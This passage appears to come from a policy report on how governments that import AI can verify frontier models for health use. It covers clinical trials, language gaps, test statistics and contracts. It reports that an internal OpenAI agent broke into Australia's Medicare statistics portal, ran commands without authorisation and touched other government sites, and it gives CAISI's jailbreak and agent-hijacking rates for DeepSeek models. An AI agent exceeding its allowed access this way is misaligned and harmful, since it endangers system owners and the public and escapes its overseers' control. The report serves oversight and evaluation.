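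| | Model alone names a relevant condition | Model mentions one while talking to a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The model that scored lowest on its own scored highest in conversation, although chance could explain that. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, which was about 26 percentage points below their average score alone. Users' final answers included a relevant condition even less often, by at least another 34 points.

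Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. The models made mistakes too. Two users described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

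Users also struggled to pick out the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. The users' final lists were 38.7% correct, only slightly better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random.

Tests without human participants didn't predict these failures. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated patients played by a language model, the results were better than those of real people and only weakly related to them. This is a reason for caution about Anthropic's long-conversation tests of Opus 5, in which another Claude model plays the user, though those tests cover different subjects and use newer models.

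People who are actually ill may behave differently from people acting out a scenario. They know their symptoms without having to look for them in a text, but they may be frightened or confused. All three models are now old. A newer one that asks better questions could recover some of the missing information, but the user would still have to choose among its suggestions.

The problem could easily arise outside medicine. Someone applying for a disability benefit may not mention an old injury because they don't know it affects the claim. A chatbot that gives perfect answers from complete case files would then give that person the wrong advice.

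### An assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

Trained staff should lose less information than patients do, since they know which symptoms matter. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, treat most of the patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) is a study of a tool there called AI Consult. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it and write it up. Many of the other authors work for Penda, which helped develop the tool.

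AI Consult sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can ignore the advice.

An earlier version of the tool had passed a safety check in which Penda's reviewers examined 100 cases. They found no unsafe advice and rated the advice above neutral in 85 of the 99 cases they could score. But clinicians had to click a button to get the advice, and they used the tool in only about 60% of visits. The check was probably right about the advice, but it couldn't measure how often clinicians would use it.

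Penda made the next version run automatically. From January to April 2025, it gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The paper's headline figure is 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians recruited by OpenAI then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

In the main part of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, avoiding one treatment error in about every 14 visits. These figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, so most of the errors remained.

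The gains came mainly after Penda changed how its clinics worked. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could be due to chance. The tool responded slowly, and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, too late for advice. Penda sped up the software and coached clinicians to write notes during the visit. It also showed each clinician how their response to red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the comparison group, where the tool ran silently.

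Two deaths show why it matters whether advice reaches the clinician. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who didn't have the tool. The silent version had raised several red alerts, but the clinician couldn't see them. An infant with low oxygen died early in the study after seeing a clinician who did have the tool. The model identified the danger in this case too, but red alerts didn't reliably appear on the screen then, so the clinician may not have seen them.

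Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Over eight hours of back-to-back visits, that would mean about 29 patients instead of 37, which might be too large a drop for a crowded public clinic.

### Better notes, similar recoveries

It is less clear whether patients benefited. When Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could explain the difference, and only about 40% of patients responded.

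A randomised trial at Penda then measured patients' health more carefully. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,691 patients whom 103 clinical officers treated between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Two authors held stock options in Penda. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical help but had no role in the trial.

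Expert reviewers again preferred the notes of clinicians who had AI Consult. These clinicians' odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times those of clinicians without it. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. Failures included patients returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

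The two groups had very different numbers of patients at some clinics. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have helped modestly or made no difference.

With so few failures, there wasn't much room for improvement. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. They estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinical officer who says AI Consult helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Such cases could be real but too rare for this trial to detect. Reporters are also less likely to hear about a child whose illness the tool missed.

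Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. The reviewers judged 91.8% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%, and the reviewers thought the clinicians' decision whether to follow it was unjustified in 71.6%. The trial added no incentives to use the tool. But clinicians shouldn't follow every alert, because the reviewers considered 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate.

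The clinicians in the comparison group may also have been unusually good. The trial began four days after the first study ended, so some of them had probably used the tool before. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians learned over time to avoid triggering red alerts, and any lessons the comparison group remembered would make the tool's effect look smaller.

Notes are an imperfect measure of care, especially when the tool being tested encourages clinicians to write more. By the end of the first study, notes were about 22% longer with AI Consult. A fuller note may lead a reviewer to think the care was better even if the patient got the same treatment.

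*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) largely avoided this problem at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinics examined and treated the same patients, and the researchers used the physicians' blinded assessments to compare the plans. Laboratory tests for common conditions provided another check.

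On average, the feedback didn't significantly improve the physicians' assessments or the detection of the tested conditions. Academic physicians who later reviewed a selected sample did see better management of long-term risks. The health workers were only slightly more likely to follow a recommendation when it agreed with the physician's decisions. Like the British participants, they had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones.

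### The photographs a test left out

Google's eye-screening system in Thailand is an older example and wasn't a frontier model. It only checked photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. It is still relevant because a more capable model would also need readable photographs, a working internet connection and somewhere to send the patient.

The developers had tested the system on Thai patients before the clinics used it. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. But all of these images were clear enough to grade.

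Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. Google ran this fieldwork with Thailand's Ministry of Public Health. Many nurses had to take photographs in unsuitable lighting, and the system rejected images that weren't clear enough. Slow internet connections delayed the results. Patients whose photographs were rejected might have to travel to a distant hospital, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because of the journey.

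The system's accuracy held up in use. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a study of 7,651 patients in the Thai programme between 2018 and 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate in detecting sight-threatening retinopathy, and specialists checked every image as a precaution. The programme referred 31.5% of patients, for reasons that included disease, poor eyesight and unreadable photographs.

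The earlier test was therefore a good guide to how the system would read a clear photograph, but it couldn't show how often nurses could take one. The ministry would face the same problem if it tested its chatbot only on complete, well-written questions.

### Smaller and adapted models

Clinics may also run a different model from the one foreign experts tested. A clinic with an unreliable internet connection might choose a small model that runs on its own computer. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models and one frontier model with matched questions in English and Hausa, a language of northern Nigeria and the Sahel. The questions concerned malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. In one, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop treatment. Stopping then could encourage drug resistance.

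Two fluent Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, on a scale from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one. The small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, while the frontier model scored 2.00 and 1.75. Two of the small models had extra medical training but did no better in Hausa. One of these often returned nothing, and Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model, sometimes answered in Swahili.

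The study involved only 128 answers and no patients. The two markers disagreed about which answers were harmful, so the share of harmful Hausa answers from the small models was 25% or 38%, depending on how the researchers counted them. But the second marker independently found a similar gap in correctness, scoring the small models 0.18 in Hausa and the frontier model 2.00. A foreign evaluation of a frontier model would therefore be poor evidence about the small model that a rural clinic can run.

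A vendor can also make a model worse by adapting it. *HerHealthEval* (2026) tested how well models judge whether a woman's message about her health means she should see a doctor. Before extra training in several languages, one model wrongly labelled as routine 72% of the English cases that needed a doctor. After the training, the error rate in English was 71%, but in French and Arabic it rose from about 63% to 99%, or roughly 173 of 174 cases.

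The adapted model also gave the same judgement in French and Arabic more often, because it called almost everything routine. A vendor who checked only the English results and the agreement between languages might have approved the update. A further correction brought the error rate below 60% in all three languages, which would still be far too high for a clinic.

### Where existing care is poor

A chatbot's value depends partly on what it replaces. The British control group could search a huge amount of medical advice in English, so a chatbot that gave British users no advantage might still help someone who reads only Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language.

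*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026) compared models' answers with those of local clinicians in Rwanda. Gemini-2 averaged 4.49 out of 5 and beat general practitioners by 0.83 points. The models did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda but still outscored the clinicians, and each of their answers cost less than a five-hundredth as much as a clinician's. These results are promising, but they measure the quality of the answers rather than how much users benefit from them. The British participants got little benefit from models that also did well when tested alone.

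The quality of existing care matters for the Thai system too. Beede and colleagues found that nurses varied in their ability to assess retinal photographs. Thailand had about 1,500 ophthalmologists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, or one for every 3,000. Even a system that rejected many photographs might have improved care if it assessed the rest well and the patients it referred could reach a hospital.

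Agweyu and colleagues suggest that AI Consult might help more at clinics with lower standards than Penda's. Penda already audited its clinicians' work and gave them regular feedback, so they may have had fewer errors left to prevent. But Penda also had computerised records and managers with time to coach staff, which many clinics with worse care lack. The table uses invented numbers to show how these differences could work against each other.

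| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a serious error | 30% | 60% |
| Share of those errors that the tool flags | 60% | 60% |
| Share of flagged errors that staff correct | 50% | 10% |
| **Visits in which the tool prevents an error** | **9%** | **3.6%** |

The tool is equally accurate at both clinics. Clinic B has twice as many errors to prevent, but the tool does less good there because staff rarely act on its advice. If they corrected 25% of flagged errors, clinic B would gain as much as clinic A. If they corrected 50%, the tool would prevent an error in 18% of visits, twice the rate at clinic A. A foreign trial can therefore overstate or understate the benefit at home, depending on how many errors staff make now and how often they would act on the advice.

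Larger deployments are already planned. The Borgen Project reports that in January 2026, before Agweyu and colleagues published their results, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million investment in AI tools for 1,000 clinics, starting in Rwanda. The following month, the foundation and two partners committed $60 million to research on AI in health care in low- and middle-income countries. That research would be more useful to other governments if it recorded the existing error rate and how often staff acted on the AI's advice, because a ministry could then compare both figures with its own clinics' figures.

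## Can an importing government check what it is given?

A foreign trial or test helps the ministry only if the vendor's chatbot is the same system the researchers studied, and remains so after the ministry signs. To check this, the ministry needs enough access to test the chatbot and some way to confirm that it is the same system. It also needs prompt notice when something changes or goes wrong, and a way to carry on if the provider withdraws the model.

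### What testers can see

Most importing governments can reach a closed model only through its public interface. They can send it patients' questions in their own languages and count the unsafe answers, which is enough for a bridging test. But they can't always tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it, and they can't switch the filter off to see how the model would respond to an attacker who got past it.

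Testers with access before release can find faults in time for the developer to fix them, as the UK's institute did with GPT-5. Wählisch (2026) points out in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that this access depends on companies choosing to cooperate, so an institute that criticises a developer too forcefully may lose it. The developer can also mention the government's tests in its system card without disclosing what the testers found or whether they thought its response was adequate, so a ministry learns very little from such a mention.

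Downloaded weights give testers the most control. They can run the model on their own computers, train away its refusals, ask the same question thousands of times and keep a copy that nobody else can change. But they still have to learn how it behaves by testing it. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that even full access to the weights may not reveal why a model gave a particular answer. Tran concludes that trust will have to come from audits and certification, much as medicines regulators have approved drugs without fully understanding how they work.

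Tran expects this to give influence to countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India, which could certify systems when the United States and China don't believe each other's claims. This seems plausible for open models, but to certify a closed one, a country would need access that only the developer can grant, and the US government has already shown that it can tell developers to withhold it.

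### The American tests of DeepSeek

In September 2025, CAISI, the American testing centre, published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models' weights. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares the three with four American models on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. On average, agents using R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those using American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

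The evaluation can be criticised for its politics. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as evidence that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". An importing country could apply the same advice to American models. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) drew attention to the description of Chinese models as "adversary AI". Wählisch notes that the Trump administration had renamed the centre that year and changed its mission to put more emphasis on American competitiveness. An evaluator with that mission has a reason to choose comparisons that favour American products.

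Some of the comparisons are also of limited use to other countries. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. A third country would also want to know about misleading American narratives, but NIST doesn't report a count of those. The ratio of 12 is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since it could mean 6% against 0.5% or 60% against 5%. And if the testers ran DeepSeek's models directly but used the closed American ones through their makers' services, filters in those services may explain part of the gap.

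None of this makes the numbers wrong, and a government that distrusts them can check the most important one. If the rates are right, R1-0528 should comply with about 47 of 50 malicious requests that use the same jailbreak, and an American model with about four. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The government would need to rent a powerful server, but it wouldn't need permission from DeepSeek or CAISI. DeepSeek has released newer models, but the results still apply to anyone running R1-0528.

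### One model, two products

A closed model is harder for an importer to check, as Claude Fable and Claude Mythos show. The two share a model but have different safeguards. If a foreign institute finds that Mythos can carry out a cyberattack, every government learns something about the shared model. But the finding doesn't show what the public can get from Fable, and a refusal by Fable isn't evidence that Mythos would refuse.

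A patient's question about an infection might set off Fable's biology filter by mistake, and an older Opus model would then answer it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this happens to 4% of patients' questions, and that the older model gives unsafe answers 10% of the time, compared with 1% for Fable. The overall unsafe rate would be 1.36% (0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10%), close to Fable's own rate, but patients whose questions go to the older model would face ten times the risk of an unsafe answer. If the ministry tested only questions about headaches, it would probably miss this difference.

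A provider can also change a model or its filters without telling customers. Many providers let customers choose a fixed version, but the filters around it may still change. The ministry could look for changes by checking a new sample of conversations every month. Suppose it reads 200 each time and finds 10 unsafe answers in one month and 16 in the next. A difference at least that large would occur about one time in five even if nothing had changed. The ministry would need to read roughly 1,000 conversations a month to have a good chance of noticing a rise from 5% to 8%.

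Part of the check is much easier with downloaded weights. A checksum is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. The ministry can compare the checksum of the vendor's copy with that of the model foreign experts tested. If the vendor has trained the model further on local medical conversations, the checksums won't match, and the ministry should test again because such training can make a model worse in some languages. A match is only partly reassuring, since the vendor's instructions and filters aren't in the file.

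### The Medicare breach

Governments may need notice from companies whose products they don't use. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister released to the Australian parliament.

Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

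OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. A review of billions of past agent runs uncovered it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review followed the revelation that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at a public address for security tips. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about the breach until nine days after the email.

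The prime minister's office learned of the portal breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia, and the government then took nine days to inform its senior officials. A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened only OpenAI's delay in telling Australia. The rest of the delay came from OpenAI not monitoring its agents closely enough and from slow communication inside the Australian government.

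A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might not have been discovered without OpenAI's email. He said the company had waited because it wanted more facts, and now thought it better to give partial information early. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

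OpenAI also told the committee that it now monitors models in real time during tests. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this let it alert the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. Anthropic said it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government sites. Both companies were searching their own records, so the committee had good reason to want outsiders involved.

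An Australian inquiry wrote to the prime minister on 12 October, recommending that independent experts be placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. Few importing countries have that leverage, because developers don't train frontier models in most of them.

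The government responded on 10 November with plans for an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* says the regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations from its own review of the breach, but it hasn't published the full review. For now, the recommendations only ask officials to consider reporting deadlines, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that they create no new duty. The federal police hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

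The committee's final report goes further by proposing that evaluators have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems and activities, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Developers that train models abroad could meet the requirement through the network of AI safety institutes. Under another proposal, regulators couldn't use a company's compulsory incident reports to penalise it, though they could still investigate the incident themselves. This could encourage companies to report early, which matters a great deal when the victim might not discover the breach alone. Australia has yet to turn these recommendations into law.

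### When the model disappears

In June 2026, the same month as the breach, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Any customer who had chosen Fable for its additional safeguards also lost access.

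Suppose the ministry had built its chatbot on Fable 5 and 2,000 patients a day used it. If the old telephone line could handle 300 calls a day, a two-week suspension would leave 23,800 questions unanswered. Patients would have lost the service even if every safety test of the chatbot had been accurate.

Switching to another American model might restore the service quickly, but the next directive could cover that one too. Brookings suggests keeping open-weight models as a fallback. A provider can't withdraw a model that already runs on the ministry's own servers, although the ministry would need staff to maintain it. The servers also depend on foreign suppliers. Noetra, a Japanese project to develop domestic models for robotics and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American controls. Still, such controls would more easily block purchases of new chips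 than disable those a country already has.

A fallback model also needs its own safety evidence. If the ministry tests only Fable and then switches to an open model in an emergency, it will give patients an untested chatbot when its staff are busiest. The telephone line might be safer, even if many patients have to wait.

### What the EU can demand

The European Union has much stronger legal powers than most importers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a provider. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

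The Commission can then ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. For models that were on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

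These powers have limits. Tran complains that the Act allows disclosure only when "strictly necessary", without defining the term, and that companies can claim trade secrecy with little evidence. It is also unclear whether the Commission could have acted on an incident like the Medicare breach, because the agent was using an unreleased model and the Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

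A health ministry outside the EU would benefit if the Commission made a developer fix a fault for everyone. But the ministry would have no right to see the Commission's findings, and the developer could limit the fix to the European version.

Germany will soon have more expertise to go with the EU's powers. Its National Security Council decided in June to create an AI Security Institute, but Wählisch reports that the government hasn't settled what the institute will do. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants it to study only the threats that frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence also want it to cover the use of AI in areas such as health care, employment and public services. The wider remit would be more useful to a health ministry, but it would give the same staff more work.

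The government also has to decide who can demand a fix when the institute finds a serious threat, and when the institute must involve the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. A formal link to the AI Office would be especially valuable because a German finding could lead the Commission to restrict a model across the EU. The UK's institute may be better at finding dangerous capabilities, but it can't force a company to delay a release.

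### What a small state can get by contract

A small country outside the EU has no comparable powers over a foreign developer, so it mostly has to ask for what it needs as a customer.

| | A contract could provide | A contract couldn't provide |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A test account with the same settings as the patients' chatbot | A right to test models that the developer hasn't offered for sale |
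| Identity | A fixed version, a list of filters and fallback models, and a promise to announce changes | Proof that the provider has kept the promise |
| Notice | A deadline for reporting incidents, and a named official to contact | Reports from companies that the ministry doesn't buy from |
| Continuity | Notice before planned withdrawals, and help with moving to another model | Protection from an order by the provider's government |

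The ministry in this example buys from a vendor, which buys from the developer. If the developer never promises the vendor notice of a new filter, the vendor can't reliably promise it to the ministry. The ministry should therefore ask to see the relevant terms of the vendor's agreement with the developer. A small buyer may get few of these promises on its own, which is another reason for health ministries to negotiate together.

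A contract can also specify what test reports must contain. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department, ISED, would be a starting point. It recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test and the uses it applies to, explain the method, identify the version and settings, report uncertainty, and disclose conflicts of interest. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The model's true success rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 may be no better. A vendor who advertises the four-point lead should have to show that range too.

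Evaluators have to keep jailbreak methods from the public, but ISED suggests they could share them securely with developers or with trusted government institutions, such as members of the Network. A ministry in a non-member country can't be sure of receiving these methods. For datasets too dangerous to publish, ISED suggests describing how evaluators built and checked them, perhaps with made-up examples.

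Under the guidance, evaluators should describe which languages a dataset uses, but they don't have to report a separate score for each. The ministry needs those scores for reweighting. It could require them in the contract, along with the number of questions in each language. The evaluator could provide both without revealing any questions.

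## What to verify before deployment

A health ministry with three or four people to spare can't repeat the tests in a 200-page system card, but it can check the claims most likely to fail in its own clinics. The procedure below combines published government guidance with the evidence on languages, users and access. No government has adopted the whole procedure, and its thresholds are only illustrations.

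1. Define the use and the harms.
2. List every safety claim the ministry relies on.
3. Match the tested system to the deployed one.
4. Sort the claims into those to accept, bridge, test locally or secure by contract.
5. Run the local tests.
6. Pilot the system with staff.
7. Set stopping rules, incident reporting and a fallback.
8. Retest after updates.

Australia and Kenya both import frontier AI and have official material for comparison. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2025), which advises the government on buying technology, released guidance on AI procurement in December 2025. It also publishes a technical standard and a model contract. Kenya has a draft national policy that would require checks on high-risk systems.

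In this invented worked example, a ministry wants an assistant that answers messages in Kiswahili and English from pregnant women and new mothers at 200 public clinics. It runs on a closed frontier model, which a local vendor buys from an American developer. The assistant can alert a nurse at the woman's clinic, but it can't prescribe anything.

### The use and its harms

Midwives and mothers should help write the list of harms, because they know which mistakes would matter in these clinics. Suppose they settle on five:

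- missing an emergency, such as heavy bleeding
- giving dangerous advice about medicines or home remedies
- giving dangerous advice about a newborn
- responding badly to a woman who mentions violence or suicide
- revealing a pregnancy to someone else who uses the phone

Each harm needs a rule that two graders would apply the same way. For example, an answer to an emergency fails if it doesn't tell the woman to go to a hospital now. An assistant that sent everyone to hospital would pass that test, so the ministry should also count unnecessary referrals in answers to ordinary questions.

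The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) has similar criteria for defining the problem and analysing harms. Under the standard, agencies should also assess alternatives that don't use AI. In this case, the alternative might be more nurses on an existing telephone line.

### The claims and the tested system

The vendor calls the assistant "safe in Kiswahili and English" in its brochure. The ministry should break this into separate claims that could each be false, and record who tested each one, on which version, in which language and with how many cases. It should also list its own untested assumptions, for example that nurses will respond to the alerts.

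The ministry can then compare the tested system with the one on offer. Suppose the developer tested the model at its highest effort setting, but the vendor uses a lower one to save money. The vendor also translates Kiswahili messages into English before sending them to the model, and translates the answers back. A Kiswahili test of the model alone would be nearly irrelevant, because the model in this product receives only English. The translation software could turn a correct answer into a dangerous one, so the ministry has to test the whole product.

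A quick check can reveal other differences. Suppose the developer reports a score of 90% on a public set of medical questions, but the ministry's version of the model answers only 78 out of 100 questions from that set correctly. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the ministry should ask the vendor what it changed before testing anything else.

### Sorting the claims

| Claim | Decision | Reason |
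|---|---|---|
| An independent foreign institute found that the model gives little help with weapons | Accept | The ministry has no experts to check this, and its assistant adds little to what the public can already get from the model |
| The assistant answers medical questions accurately in English | Bridge | Most medical facts hold in both countries, but doctors wrote the developer's questions |
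| It responds safely in English to women who mention suicide | Bridge | The developer tested this, but with different users and foreign helplines |
| It resists attempts to override its instructions | Bridge | Foreign testers are more skilled, but such attempts can work better in other languages |
| It recognises an emergency that a woman describes in Kiswahili | Test locally | The developer has no Kiswahili results, and the vendor has added translation |
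| It warns against dangerous local remedies | Test locally | Foreign graders may not know the remedies |
| It doesn't reveal a pregnancy to someone else using the phone | Test locally | The risk depends on how families share phones and what the vendor stores |
| Nurses act on its alerts | Test locally, in the pilot | This depends on staffing, and the developer's tests didn't include the nurses |
| The model, filters and instructions stay the same | Secure by contract | The ministry may notice a change but can't prevent one |
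| The provider reports incidents quickly | Secure by contract | A test can't show what a company will do later |

The ministry can't use another model's results in place of the missing Kiswahili results. Vij and colleagues found that Kiswahili results for the two models they tested differed by up to 31 percentage points within a single category of harm.

A bridging test needs a rule for when to stop trusting the foreign result. Suppose the developer reports unsafe answers to 1% of English questions about newborns. If that rate held locally, 300 new questions from local mothers would produce about three unsafe answers. The ministry could decide that seven or more means the foreign rate doesn't apply. If the true local rate were 1%, the test would reach seven only about 3% of the time. A true rate of 5% would almost always trigger the rule, but a rate of 2%, double the developer's figure, would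 go undetected about 60% of the time.

The ministry could borrow wording from the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* for the claims it secures by contract. The template allows the vendor to use only a model that the specification names or the buyer approves in writing. The vendor also needs approval before any change that would break the buyer's requirements for the model, such as its country of origin, its ownership and where it processes data. A new filter might not break any of these requirements. The ministry should therefore add the model's version, filters, instructions and translation software to its own specification, or the vendor could change them without asking.

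### How many answers to read

Suppose the assistant handles 300 emergency messages in Kiswahili without a failure. The true failure rate could still be above zero, but it is probably below 1%. If it were exactly 1%, a clean run of 300 would occur only about one time in 20 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Statisticians call this the 95% upper limit. For n answers without a failure, it is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

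Putting an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate takes about 3,000 answers with no failures. The Network's joint test had between 100 and 251 prompts for each harm, and no failures on 100 prompts would put the limit at about 3%.

Whether a 1% failure rate is low enough depends on how often emergencies arise. Suppose each clinic's patients have 25 conversations a day with the assistant, or 5,000 across the country, and 2% of these conversations concern an emergency. Of those 100 emergencies a day, the assistant would miss one a day at a 1% failure rate, or one every ten days at 0.1%. The ministry could grade another 2,700 answers to establish the 0.1% limit. It might do better to have the vendor put a fixed list of danger signs under every answer, which would reach women even when the model misses the emergency.

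Testing five harm categories in two languages, with 300 answers per category in each language, means grading 3,000 answers. At three minutes per answer, one midwife would need 150 hours, or about four weeks. Reaching 0.1% for every harm in both languages would take 30,000 answers and 1,500 hours.

Even if all 3,000 answers are safe, the ministry can conclude only that the average failure rate across the ten groups is below about 0.1% and that the rate in any single group is below about 1%. Testing ten groups also makes it more likely that at least one will show no failures by chance. If the true rate were 1% in every group, the chance of this would be about 40%.

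These limits assume that the questions are independent and represent what women will ask. Sixty situations worded in five ways each make 300 questions, but if the assistant tends to get all five wordings right or all five wrong, they give little more information than 60 independent questions, and the limit would be about 5%. Real messages from many clinics are a better source than the cases nurses remember, because people tend to remember unusual ones. The emergencies have to come from a separate sample, since 300 ordinary messages would contain only about six.

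The ministry should also decide in advance what counts as a pass. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends agreeing on the experiments before testing starts. A rule of no failures in 300 answers is strict, because an assistant with a true failure rate of only 0.3% would fail it about 59% of the time. Allowing one failure in about 475 answers gives the same 1% limit on the failure rate. But the ministry has to choose that plan at the start, because extending the test only after seeing a failure makes passing too easy.

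If the assistant fails 12 of 300 questions, the observed failure rate is 4%, and the true rate is probably between 2% and 7%. If the vendor fixes the faults, the ministry needs new questions to test the repair. If it reuses the old ones, it learns only that the vendor has fixed those 12 answers.

### When a model does the grading

An LLM judge could grade all 3,000 answers in a few hours, but its mistakes would change the failure rate. The ministry can correct for them if it knows two things about the judge. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that the judge flags as unsafe, and specificity is the share of safe answers that it passes. Then

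$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose the judge flags 4% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. The true rate is then (0.04 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.02 ÷ 0.78, which is about 2.6%.

Counting answers shows why the rate falls:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
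| Unsafe answers | 62 | 15 | 77 |
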